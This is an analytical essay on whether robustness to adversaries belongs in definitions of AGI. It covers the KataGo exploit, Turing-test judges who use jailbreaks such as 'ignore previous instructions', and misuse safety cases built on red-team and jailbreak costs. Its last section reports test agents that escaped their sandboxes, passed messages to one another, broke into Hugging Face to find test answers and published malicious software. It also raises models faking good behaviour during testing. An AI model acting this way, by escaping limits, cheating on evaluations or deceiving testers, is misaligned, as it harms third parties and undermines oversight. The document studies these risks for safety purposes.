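Suppose again that a program on a game server with 1,000 players wins 99.1% of its games against ordinary players and 1% against those who know an exploit. If ten players know the exploit, the program's average is 98.1%, and its tail score with $\delta$ = 1% is 99.1%, because those ten are exactly the 1% of players that the score ignores. If an eleventh player learns it, the average falls only to 98.0%, but the tail score falls to 1%. The tail score is therefore better than the average at revealing the exploit, but only once the share of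 players who know it exceeds $\delta$, which somebody chose in advance.

Majumdar also considers a worst-case score and rejects it. Suppose one system scores 0.95 on each of a million tasks and another scores 0.2 on each. If we add a single hostile task on which both score zero, both worst-case scores fall to zero, so a definition based on that score couldn't distinguish an excellent system from a poor one. This argument is sound if anyone may add any task, but it is much weaker once the definition limits what an adversary can do, which is why security researchers insist on stating an attack budget.

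### Small shifts and limited attackers

Majumdar claims that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can stop a system from being an AGI. The proof works by mixing in a task that the system fails. If that task makes up a fraction $\eta$ of the new distribution, the system fails at least that fraction of tasks, so it violates the breadth condition whenever $\eta$ exceeds the permitted failure rate.

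This proof doesn't cover arbitrarily small changes, because $\eta$ has to be larger than a failure rate that the definition fixes. Suppose the definition lets a system fail 5% of tasks and the system fails 1%. It would lose its status only if someone replaced more than 4% of all tasks, swapping ones it passes for ones it fails. An arbitrarily small change could disqualify only a system already at the limit.

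In a related theorem, Majumdar concludes that a system isn't robust if some permitted change to the tasks makes its performance drop noticeably on any share of them, however small. But the last step of the proof works only if the robustness condition allows no failures. If the condition allows failures on 1% of tasks, and the change causes them on 0.1%, the system still meets it.

The robustness condition can miss an adaptive adversary because it applies to one kind of change at a time, such as rephrasing a question or adding noise. It requires that no single kind of change lower the score by more than a set margin on more than a fraction $\delta$ of tasks. The image classifier discussed earlier faces three attacks, each of which fools it on a different 20% of images. With $\delta$ = 20%, it meets the condition for each attack alone, but an adversary who chooses among them can fool it on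 60% of images. The classifier would fail the condition only if the permitted changes included "use whichever attack works on this image".

These theorems have little bearing on an attacker with limited means. The budget $B$ limits the agent, but the shifts in the distribution require no resources and no particular actor causes them. Real attackers have to find a task that the system fails and then get the system to face it often enough to matter.

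Majumdar's framework can accommodate such an attacker with one addition. Let $\mathcal{P}_b$ be the set of distributions that an attacker with budget $b$ could bring about. A suitable score is then

$$\min_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}_b} \mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B)$$

If an exploiter on the game server can take up at most 5% of the program's games, this score is 0.95 × 0.991 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 94%. If the exploiter can recruit half the players, the score is 50%. Majumdar also shows that when the attacker can choose any distribution of tasks, the lowest possible average equals the score on the worst task. Average-case and worst-case performance are therefore the two ends of one scale, and a system's position between them depends on how much an attacker can change the tasks it faces.

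Majumdar also argues that no program could correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is an AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which applies to nearly every interesting question about what programs do, including whether an arbitrary program always makes legal moves in Go. People can still check a particular Go program, and they can likewise test a particular system against attackers with a stated budget.

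### Definitions with an opponent built in

A few researchers have defined intelligence by performance against an adversary. In 2008 Bill Hibbard described a game between a predictor and an evader. In each round, the evader chooses 0 or 1 and the predictor tries to guess which. Both can see all the earlier rounds. Hibbard later proposed measuring a predictor's intelligence by the computing power of the evaders it can master, meaning that after some point it predicts them correctly every time.

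No predictor can master every evader. If the predictor follows fixed rules, an evader can run a copy of it, see what it is about to guess and choose the opposite. This takes slightly more computing power than the predictor uses, so the game becomes a computing arms race. A predictor that guesses at random is right half the time against any evader but never masters one, like a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each.

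Hibbard's measure rates a predictor by how much computing power an opponent needs to defeat it. By analogy, KataGo does surprisingly badly. An evader that copies its target needs at least as much computing power as the target, but Wang and colleagues' program was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won most of its games using 600 visits per move against KataGo's ten million.

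Scott Garrabrant and colleagues put a different kind of adversary into logical induction, their 2016 theory of how to hold reasonable beliefs about mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. They treat a belief as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If you think the claim is 20% likely, you must buy or sell the ticket for 20 cents. The adversaries are traders who look for wrong prices. Your beliefs are good if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

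Suppose you always put a 20% chance on a far-off digit of pi being a 7, so you will pay 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells you these tickets makes an average of 10 cents on each. The trader can do this indefinitely if it keeps its bets small compared with its funds. You have to lower your price towards 10 cents to stop the losses.

"Efficient" means that the trader's computing time can't grow too fast, and this limit acts as an attack budget. A trader's orders may depend on today's prices but must change gradually as the prices change. Otherwise, a trader could exploit the market at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard, although theirs is far too slow for practical use.

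The standard allows traders to fool you, and you may lose heavily, as long as no trader can keep fooling you forever. It is a precise version of the view that failing to learn is worse than losing once. It is weak as a safety requirement because it sets no limit on how much you can lose before you learn.

KataGo's estimates of its own chances fail this test badly. While Wang and colleagues' program builds the ring, KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99%, so a trader could buy a ticket for about a cent that pays $1 if KataGo loses. At 4,096 visits, KataGo loses 97% of these games. A frozen KataGo would not learn from these losses, so the trader could keep buying tickets at the same price.

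*The Hawk Effect* treats competence and resistance to attack as separate dimensions. It adjusts its measure of competence to allow comparison across fields, an idea inspired by Hutter's work, and proposes an Adversarial Work Criterion to measure the effort an attack takes. The paper presents collapse under attack as a structural risk for any deployed system of finite capacity.

Using two axes, one for competence and one for the work an adversary needs to do, keeps both results about KataGo, but the second axis is hard to interpret. Finding the ring trick took about 2,200 days of computing on one graphics processor. Since then, a good amateur has only needed an explanation and some practice. The work fell even though KataGo's 2022 network hasn't changed, so a score for adversarial work needs a date and a note on whether it measures discovering an exploit or using one that is already public.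 The axes also can't rank two systems when one is more competent and the other is harder to break. A yes-or-no definition of AGI would still need a minimum for each axis.

### Whether intelligence removes exploitable flaws

A separate robustness requirement would be unnecessary if sufficiently intelligent systems couldn't have exploitable flaws. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) argues that even a superintelligent system could have an "Achilles heel", a weakness that seldom or never causes failures in ordinary use but leads to predictably bad decisions in certain situations. Developers could introduce this weakness through design or training, and it would persist. Casper's argument challenges the assumption that people, by definition, can't reliably outsmart an AGI.

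In one of Casper's examples, an agent follows causal decision theory, which recommends the action that would cause the best results. A predictor who has read the agent's code offers it two boxes. The predictor puts a $1 loss in the box it expects the agent to choose and a $3 prize in the other. The predictor is always right, so the agent loses $1 every time it plays.

The agent could refuse, but its theory never recommends this. Let $p$ be the agent's estimate of the chance that the predictor expects it to choose box A. The boxes are already full, so the agent values them at

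$$A: \; 3 - 4p \qquad\qquad B: \; 4p - 1$$

These values add up to 2 whatever $p$ is, so the agent expects at least one box to be worth $1 or more. It therefore plays again and loses another dollar. It might still do everything else very well, because hardly anyone meets a perfect predictor by accident.

The example shows that good performance across ordinary situations doesn't logically rule out an exploitable flaw. It is less convincing as evidence that real superintelligent systems would keep such flaws. Casper's hypothesis requires the flaw to be stable, but a system that could notice it had lost a hundred times in a row might override its theory and refuse to continue. Casper says the hypothesis would be false if developers could rarely or never build such flaws into systems at or above the level of AGI. KataGo's ring trick is at least a real case of a flaw that went unnoticed in ordinary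 play and survived a lot of training, though KataGo can't reflect on its losses. Some of these weaknesses might even be useful. Casper includes a system's willingness to let people switch it off, which may conflict with the system's goals but would help people keep control of it.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020) argue in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that a system can be intelligent despite serious weaknesses. They are responding to Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. In their view, this definition leaves out "Fragile Geniuses", such as a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably get fed or dressed. They add that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, since we would struggle to find food or treat an injury without other people and their technology. They also describe "Resilient Experts", such as bees, which navigate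 by landmarks, the sun, polarised light and a record of their own movements, so they can use one method when another fails.

Their geniuses are fragile when circumstances are uncertain or resources are scarce, not when an opponent is looking for a weakness. The composer's troubles also lie outside music, and being unable to cook doesn't make someone a bad composer. KataGo's weakness is in Go, the one thing it does. A closer human parallel would be a composer whose symphonies were bad whenever a rival suggested the opening bars. We might still admire the other symphonies, but we would want to know about this weakness before commissioning one.

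### KataGo under each definition

If applied to Go alone, the definitions would differ on whether KataGo's vulnerability to the ring trick makes it a weaker Go player.

| What the definition measures | Effect of the ring trick on KataGo's standing |
|---|---|
| Performance at paid work | None, unless its users face opponents who know the trick |
| Percentile among skilled adults | Depends on which opponents it has to beat |
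| Ten tested abilities | None |
| Reward across all computable environments | Some loss, mainly through general learners |
| Average over a distribution of tasks | Small while the trick is rare, large once it spreads |
| Lowest average that a limited attacker can cause | Large, if the attacker's budget covers the trick |
| Computing power of the opponents it masters | Large, since it loses to programs that use much less |
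| Whether a trader can profit without limit | Fails while frozen |
| Competence and adversarial work | High on the first, lower on the second |

KataGo does well against opponents the evaluator chose before seeing how it plays, but badly against opponents who can study it first and then choose how often to exploit the weaknesses they find. Whether to call it superhuman at Go therefore depends more on who picks the opponents and when than on how a definition describes intelligence.

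The definitions with built-in opponents don't require a system to be unbeatable. Hibbard limits the opponent's computing power, and Garrabrant and colleagues allow the system to lose any finite amount to the traders who bet against it. KataGo fails the traders' test because it no longer learns, so it would be fairer to test the program together with the developers who retrain it. The results so far aren't encouraging even then, since researchers trained new attackers that beat every defended version they tested.

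None of these adversarial definitions includes a human score. Hibbard's measure could rank a person only if somebody worked out which evaders that person can master. A fast enough trader would presumably make money for years by betting against people's beliefs. To turn any of these definitions into a definition of AGI, researchers would first have to find out how large an attack budget is needed to beat a competent adult at the same task.

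## Tests and forecasts that require a hostile judge

The Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, already includes a person who is trying to make the machine fail. Some of the most widely quoted forecasts of when AGI will arrive also require a system to withstand hours of questioning by people trying to expose it as a machine.

### Turing's interrogator

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part (quoted in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, 2024). In the version most researchers use now, a judge talks to one person and one machine and has to pick the person.

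The judge can ask about anything and follow up on any answer that seems odd. Turing compared this to an oral exam, which can show whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion" (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, *Judging the Judges*). A student who has only memorised the answers to a published list of questions will struggle to explain them when the examiner asks for reasons.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this was a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, although people often treat it as the pass mark.

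Turing's prediction shows that he was thinking in averages. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) stresses that a machine passes or fails before many judges rather than one. Each judge tries to expose the machine, but the result is averaged over all of them, so one judge with a very effective trick hardly changes it unless the others learn the trick too.

### What questioning can prove

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares the test to an interactive proof in computer science, in which a prover convinces a verifier of a claim by answering questions it couldn't keep answering correctly if the claim were false.

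Suppose the prover claims that two huge networks of points and links differ by more than the names of their points. The verifier secretly picks one at random, scrambles the names and asks which network it came from. A capable prover can always tell if the claim is true, but if it is false, the scrambled copy matches both networks and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly $k$ times in a row is $1/2^k$, less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

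Shieber treats conversations in a similar way. Say that a system has a general ability to converse if it would respond sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. A judge tries $k$ of them, chosen at random, and passes the system if it responds sensibly in over 75%. The chance of passing a system that lacks the ability is then less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

or about 1 in 500 after 100 conversations.

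This also answers the objection that a look-up table could pass. Such a table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber generously estimates that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits, and a table covering every conversation of about 140 words would use them all. Less than a minute of free questioning is therefore enough to expose a machine that relies on memorised answers.

The argument defends the test well as a measure of average-case ability. But a system that talked nonsense in a fifth of all possible conversations would almost certainly pass, given enough rounds, and random sampling would probably never find an exploit that needed one exact line of questioning. Shieber notes that real judges use earlier answers to choose later questions, and that this could make the test far more accurate, but the formula doesn't include that advantage.

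An interactive proof convinces only the person who chose the questions. If a judge keeps to topics that the machine handles well, the transcript looks as impressive to an outsider as one produced by a hostile judge. Shieber calls this the "cooked demo", and it is a reason to distrust any AGI milestone that a company announces by publishing a conversation.

### Models that pass

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom the judge had to identify. Judges messaged a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then chose after at most five minutes. Some of the models had instructions to adopt a persona, a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Over 1,023 games, the judges took the machine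 for the human this often:

| System | Share of its games |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the judge could only guess. GPT-4.5's score of 73% therefore depends on judges' mistaken ideas about how people write, as well as on the model. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a score above 50% shows that the researchers ran the experiment badly. That is too harsh, since real judges do have such mistaken ideas.

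The judges were not very hostile either. In 61% of games they made small talk. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or used standard jailbreaks, such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few judges did so. If those tactics caused the accuracy, teaching them to every judge beforehand would probably have made GPT-4.5's score much lower without any change to the model.

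In a related experiment, Rathi and colleagues found that judges who questioned a witness themselves were right 64% of the time, compared with 60% for people who only read the transcripts. The difference was too small to rule out chance. Interrogators are adaptive adversaries because they can ask follow-up questions, but these judges apparently gained little from being able to.

Better conditions can help judges a lot. Rahimov and colleagues tested a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, that was instructed to act human. In two-minute chats with the model alone, 44% of judges identified it. In another version, judges had five minutes to compare it with a real person, had to pass a quiz on the rules and earned a bonus for the right answer. There, 71% identified it. The team changed all of these conditions at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. They also describe an experiment by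 Temtsin and colleagues with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time.

However, newer models have done well even in longer tests. Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games, each 15 minutes long, and GPT-5 still won at least half of its games when given suitable instructions. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting it to fail (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too uncertain to count.

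That result is weaker evidence than the length of the games suggests. Judges asked an average of five questions, because they were also answering someone else's questions. The model passed because the judges did not do significantly better than chance, but with 36 games, judges with a true accuracy of 60% would usually have failed to reach significance. Many judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, which led them to the wrong answer more often than the right one.

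Expert judges might do better on their own subject. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model's answers had the right slang and facts but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. No judge in these experiments could practise on the model for weeks beforehand, the way Wang and colleagues trained their program against KataGo.

Passing the test also requires skills that have little to do with being a good worker. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges made some of their most accurate verdicts when a witness didn't know something that any AI would know, so a model has to hide its knowledge. Jones told UC San Diego Today, in *AI can seem more human than real humans in a classic Turing test*, that the test is "a game about lying for the models". An honest system would fail it even if it outperformed people at everything else.

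### Two-hour tests

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from members of the public. On 6 December 2026, the estimate for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the criteria, all of which a single system must meet. The system must average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, do well on programming problems and, with suitable robotic hardware, assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. It must also reliably pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test that allows images and audio as well as text. Under the rules, judges must ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and try to unmask the machine.

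A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor also uses two-hour interviews. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges each spend two hours messaging each of four candidates, a computer and three people the judges don't know. All four may invent a life history. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat those of at least two of the people. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

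The ranking requirement is demanding. A computer indistinguishable from a person would have an even chance of finishing in the top two of four, or slightly better because ties count in its favour. It could therefore easily fail a single trial, which is presumably one reason each session has at least three.

According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the stake in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is $20,000, and Kurzweil did not claim it when supporters of the chatbot Eugene Goostman announced that year that it had passed a Turing test. By October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

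Both sets of rules are strict about the judges but lenient about repetition. Metaculus requires only one successful demonstration. Suppose a machine has to fool two of three judges, and each judge has an 80% chance of catching it. It would pass about 10% of the time. If its developer could arrange ten such tests, it would have a two-in-three chance of passing at least once. This is the reverse of security, where repetition helps the attacker. Metaculus also requires the system to pass "reliably", so its administrators might reject a success that followed nine failures, but the single-demonstration rule leaves room for argument.

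### What the forecasts don't measure

Metaculus has a second question about a "weakly general" system, with easier criteria. The time between the two forecast dates may not be the time needed to make AI robust.

| Question | Date of estimate | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | August 2025 | 19 April 2027 |
| | 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 |
| General AI | February 2026 | April 2033 |
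| | 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 |
| | 6 December 2026 | 15 April 2030 |

On 26 October, Metaculus's forecast dates for the two questions were three years and two months apart. Both questions include a hostile judge. The weaker one requires a system to pass the kind of Turing test that would have earned a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition that ended in 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that this is the hardest of the question's four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. The stricter question has a longer test and adds robotics, so we can't tell from the gap how much of the delay comes from any one requirement.

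Another forecast suggests that something other than the hostile judge, perhaps the robot requirement, explains the later date for the stricter question. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected an AI to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test by May 2029, according to the page for Barnett's question. Four months later, they expected general AI in 2033. To estimate how much time robustness adds, a forecasting site would need two questions that were identical except that one included a hostile opponent.

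The forecast dates are unstable. Between August 2025 and October 2026, the estimate for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) shifted later by more than four months, while the estimate for general AI shifted earlier by years. The middle half of the October forecast for weakly general AI began on 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may think that a qualifying system already exists but nobody has run the required tests.

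Expectations have changed even more since 2022. That year, a Forecasting Research Institute tournament asked when a system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests, none involving a robot. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that the median answer was 2060 among people with strong forecasting records and 2046 among experts.

### Chollet's criterion

The AI researcher François Chollet, whose work influenced Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition of intelligence, proposes a milestone with no fixed test. He says we will effectively have AGI when people can no longer devise measurable problems that are feasible for humans but hard for AI.

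Chollet's team puts this into practice with a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI. When they launched ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, ordinary language models scored 0% and specialised reasoning systems under 4%, although at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. By October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the top score to reach 96.5% by the end of the year. The team has since made ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple video games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

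The criterion requires resistance to a search for weaknesses. Task designers can take as long as they like to study the latest systems, find what they do badly and build a test around it. The criterion also compares systems with people, which the formal definitions with opponents did not. KataGo's failure to handle the ring position in Go would count against it, because a novice who has heard the danger explained can handle that position. Being fooled by forged board minutes would count against a shopkeeping agent if tests showed that people usually recognized the forgery.

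"Feasible for humans" needs a threshold. About seven people on average tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so most people may have failed a puzzle that two solved. Nobody can confirm that the criterion has been met, because there might be a qualifying task that nobody has thought of. A workable version would give designers a budget, such as a year and a million dollars, and declare AGI if they found no such task.

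### A hard question and an exploit

A judge who asks hard questions looks for anything a person could do that the machine can't, while an attacker needs only one weakness, however obscure, that works repeatedly. The judge's best question may be useless once the model improves, but an exploit against a frozen system stays useful until somebody fixes it.

| Test | Who opposes the system | Search and reuse of exploits |
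|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen's games | Volunteers with 5 or 15 minutes | Hardly any, since judges meet different machines |
| Finnish test | Volunteers who ask about five questions | None planned |
| Metaculus's general AI | Judges told to unmask it, for two hours | Possible within the test, but no practice required |
| Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Three judges, two hours per candidate | Possible within the interview, but no practice required |
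| Chollet's criterion | Anyone who can design a task | Unlimited search, and a task counts until AI can do it |

Only Chollet's criterion comes close to including the kind of attacker that beat KataGo. The two-hour tests could include one if the organisers chose judges who already knew the model's weaknesses, but the rules don't require this. A system that passed either test would have shown that it could handle intelligent, suspicious questioners for two hours, but it might still give the same wrong refund to every customer who learned a certain sentence.

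### How a robustness requirement moves a date

Suppose that an AI agent can do a job well enough to replace a person, except that a fraudster has a 0.1% chance of fooling it on each attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

An employer who wants no more than a 5% chance of any failure in 1,000 attempts needs a failure rate of $1 - 0.95^{1/1000}$, or about 0.005% per attempt. That is 19.5 times lower than a rate of 0.1%, and reaching it takes about 4.3 halvings. If developers halve the failure rate every six months, the requirement adds about 26 months. A forecast of January 2028 for replacing the worker would become March 2030.

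The six months is an assumption. Progress has sometimes been faster, since the success rate of one type of attack on OpenAI's models halved more than three times between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in less than a year. But that was only one type of attack, and early failures may be easier to remove than the last few. The number of attempts matters just as much as the pace of progress:

| Attempts | Failure rate needed | Delay if failures halve every 6 months | Delay if they halve every 12 months |
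|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 26 months | 51 months |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 46 months | 91 months |

Two forecasters who agree about how quickly AI is improving could therefore differ by years because they assume different attackers. The delay also depends on the agent's failure rate when it can otherwise do the job. If developers have already reduced that rate to 0.005% by then, the requirement adds no delay.

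Real attackers' attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from earlier ones. If a fraudster starts with a 0.005% chance of success and learns enough from each failure to make the next attempt 0.5% more likely to work than the last, the chance rises only to 0.005025% on the second attempt. But over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 77%, compared with about 5% if the fraudster learned nothing.

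The damage is worse when the fraudster can reuse an exploit. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of working, the fraudster could expect one success in 1,000 tries, but an exploit that always works on a frozen agent would succeed all 1,000 times. A low average failure rate doesn't show whether an agent makes rare, scattered mistakes or fails every time somebody uses a particular trick.

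Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded much less often than they would have if the attempts were independent. So 26 months could be too long or too short. It is probably too short when attackers can adapt freely, and a newly discovered kind of attack could suddenly undo years of apparent progress.

### Which forecasts should include it

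A forecast of when AI will replace people in jobs that involve an opponent should require the AI to resist that opponent, because doing so is part of the work. The forecast should state how many attempts the agent has to withstand and which controls the employer will provide, because an approval limit might achieve in a week as much as several halvings of the agent's failure rate. The standard for the agent should be the performance of the people it replaces.

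Forecasts about AI-driven research should mostly leave out the requirement to resist adversaries. A laboratory wants its own research agents to succeed, and it can often check their results, so an agent can make repeated attempts. If it has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a reliable check can recognise a correct solution, 30 attempts give it a 96% chance of success. Even if the same agent would believe any forged memo, this would do little to slow the research as long as strangers couldn't reach the agent. Agents that read untrusted web pages or run downloaded code need some protection, but the laboratory can limit that exposure without waiting for a more robust model.

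Requiring resistance to adversaries is most misleading in forecasts of when dangerous abilities will arrive. A model that can help design a weapon has that ability whether or not it can resist a jailbreak, and weak resistance makes the ability available to more people. Anyone who plans around the arrival of robust AGI could be years late in preparing for a capable system that is easy to misuse.

One exception is the danger that an AI system could keep operating while people tried to shut it down. Those people are its adversaries, so a weakness they could exploit might push back the forecast date. But they would have to find it in time, and the weakness in KataGo went unnoticed through more than three years of public use.

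## What the answer changes in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a British military standard and applies it to the misuse of AI. If a definition of general intelligence requires too much robustness, a forecast based on it may only give a date that is too late, but a safety case based on it could help a company justify releasing a dangerous system.

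The developer starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model will not raise the risk of a biological attack above an agreed level", and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with test results or expert opinion. The developer also has to explain why that evidence is enough. For example, if testers got past a model's safeguards in 2% of attempts, the developer has to show why 2% is acceptable given how often real attackers will try.

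The main claim of a safety case can rest on inability, meaning the model couldn't cause the harm even if somebody wanted it to. It can also rest on safeguards, meaning the model could help cause the harm but its protections stop people from using it that way.

An inability claim depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get the best performance a system can give. Let $c(\pi,e)$ be how well system $\pi$ does a dangerous task under elicitation method $e$, and let $E_B$ be the methods that somebody with budget $B$ could use. For a safeguards claim, let $g(\pi,o)$ be the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop when the attacker is $o$. The two claims are then

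$$\max_{e \in E_B} c(\pi,e) < c^{*} \qquad\qquad \min_{o \in O_B} g(\pi,o) \ge g^{*}$$

where the starred values are limits set in advance. The evaluator has to use the model's best result when measuring its skill and its worst result when measuring its safeguards. Pelrine's 14 wins are no evidence that KataGo can't beat a champion, but they refute any claim that amateurs can't beat KataGo.

### Claiming that a model can't do something

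Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model can't break into a company's network by itself. The model fails all 100 attempts with a plain prompt, but this is weak evidence because it may have refused, lacked a tool or run out of time. When evaluators remove its refusals, it succeeds in three of 100 attempts. When they also give it better tools and ten times as much time, it succeeds in 22 of 100, and the safety case has to use that higher rate.

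Even after 100 failures in a row under the best conditions, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. To be 95% confident that 1,000 attempts have no more than a 5% chance of producing any success, evaluators would need to see about 58,000 failures in a row. Testing an easier task is more practical. If the model can't complete the first of five necessary steps, even with generous help, the developer has some margin for error.

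Suppose testers discover that the model abandons any attack when it reads in a file that the exercise is over. This protects only companies that have planted such a file, and the model would attack all the others at full strength. Someone who considers robustness part of intelligence might still call the model incapable of a serious attack, since any defender could stop it with a text file. The weakness could support a safeguards claim about one network, but the developer would have to show that the trick still worked after attackers had heard of it and told the model to ignore such files.

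UK AISI tests cyber abilities with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off, to measure what its *Incident Report* calls "the maximum capability of models". The best result evaluators obtain is still a lower limit on what the model can do, since somebody may later find a better way to use it.

### Claiming that safeguards will hold

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), co-written with UK AISI staff, presents a case for an imaginary developer. Tests have shown that without safeguards the developer's model could meaningfully help with a large-scale attack, so the developer can't claim that the model is unable to help. It claims instead that, with safeguards, the model adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

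The case specifies the attacker as a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. The developer hires a red team to attack the safeguards by trying to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Its members should be more skilled than the novice and have at least the same resources and information. They earn large sums for succeeding and own no shares in the company, so they have no reason to go easy on it.

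The test records how many requests each red team member gets answered and how long that takes. The developer tests account bans separately. Members of the main red team keep their accounts even when they would have been banned, and the developer adds to their scores the time a real attacker would lose to each ban.

The next step converts hours of evasion into risk. Suppose a novice with an unrestricted model would make $q$ requests a day, and let $E(r)$ be the extra time needed to get $r$ requests past the safeguards. If $p_{\text{free}}$ and $p_{\text{safe}}$ are the chances of success without and with safeguards after a given time, then

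$$p_{\text{safe}}\big(r/q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{free}}(r/q)$$

The safeguards don't make the attack impossible, but they delay each stage of it, and some attackers give up.

For example, suppose an attack takes 300 requests at ten a day and then has a 50% chance of success. Without safeguards, the attacker reaches that point on day 30. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, they reach it on day 90. Suppose also that two people a year make an attempt, and that 40% of them would persist for 30 days and 10% for 90. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successful attacks from 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 a year to 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1. The developer multiplies that number by the damage per attack and subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

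A universal jailbreak would reduce the extra 60 days to almost nothing and return the figure to 0.4. The skill of the typical novice matters little once a more skilled attacker publishes a method that anyone can copy. The imaginary developer therefore buys new jailbreaks on the black market and keeps the red team working after release, including searching the internet for others. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

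In a simulation with illustrative numbers, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. Responding within a month was therefore fast enough. This safety case can still hold after a successful attack, so it is far less demanding than a requirement that nobody ever break the model. Clymer and colleagues concede that the case would be hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, since an attacker could do the damage before anyone responded.

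The stated budget determines which test results are good enough. FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without success, which put the cost of finding one that way above about $14,000. That is less than half of this novice's $30,000 budget, so the results alone couldn't support the claim, though account bans and quick repairs might make up the difference. The case also doesn't cover a criminal group or government with more than $30,000 to spend.

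It also relies on the claim that the model behaves in tests as it will after release. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues could argue that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing, but by late 2026 this was harder to assume.

### Models that broke into real systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than its released products have. The agents were meant to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around these limits, left each other messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private data into a public dataset.

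OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that training had reinforced cheating, and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

Anthropic found four incidents in its own tests. Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but an error in an outside company's setup had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Another model stopped after identifying its targets as real.

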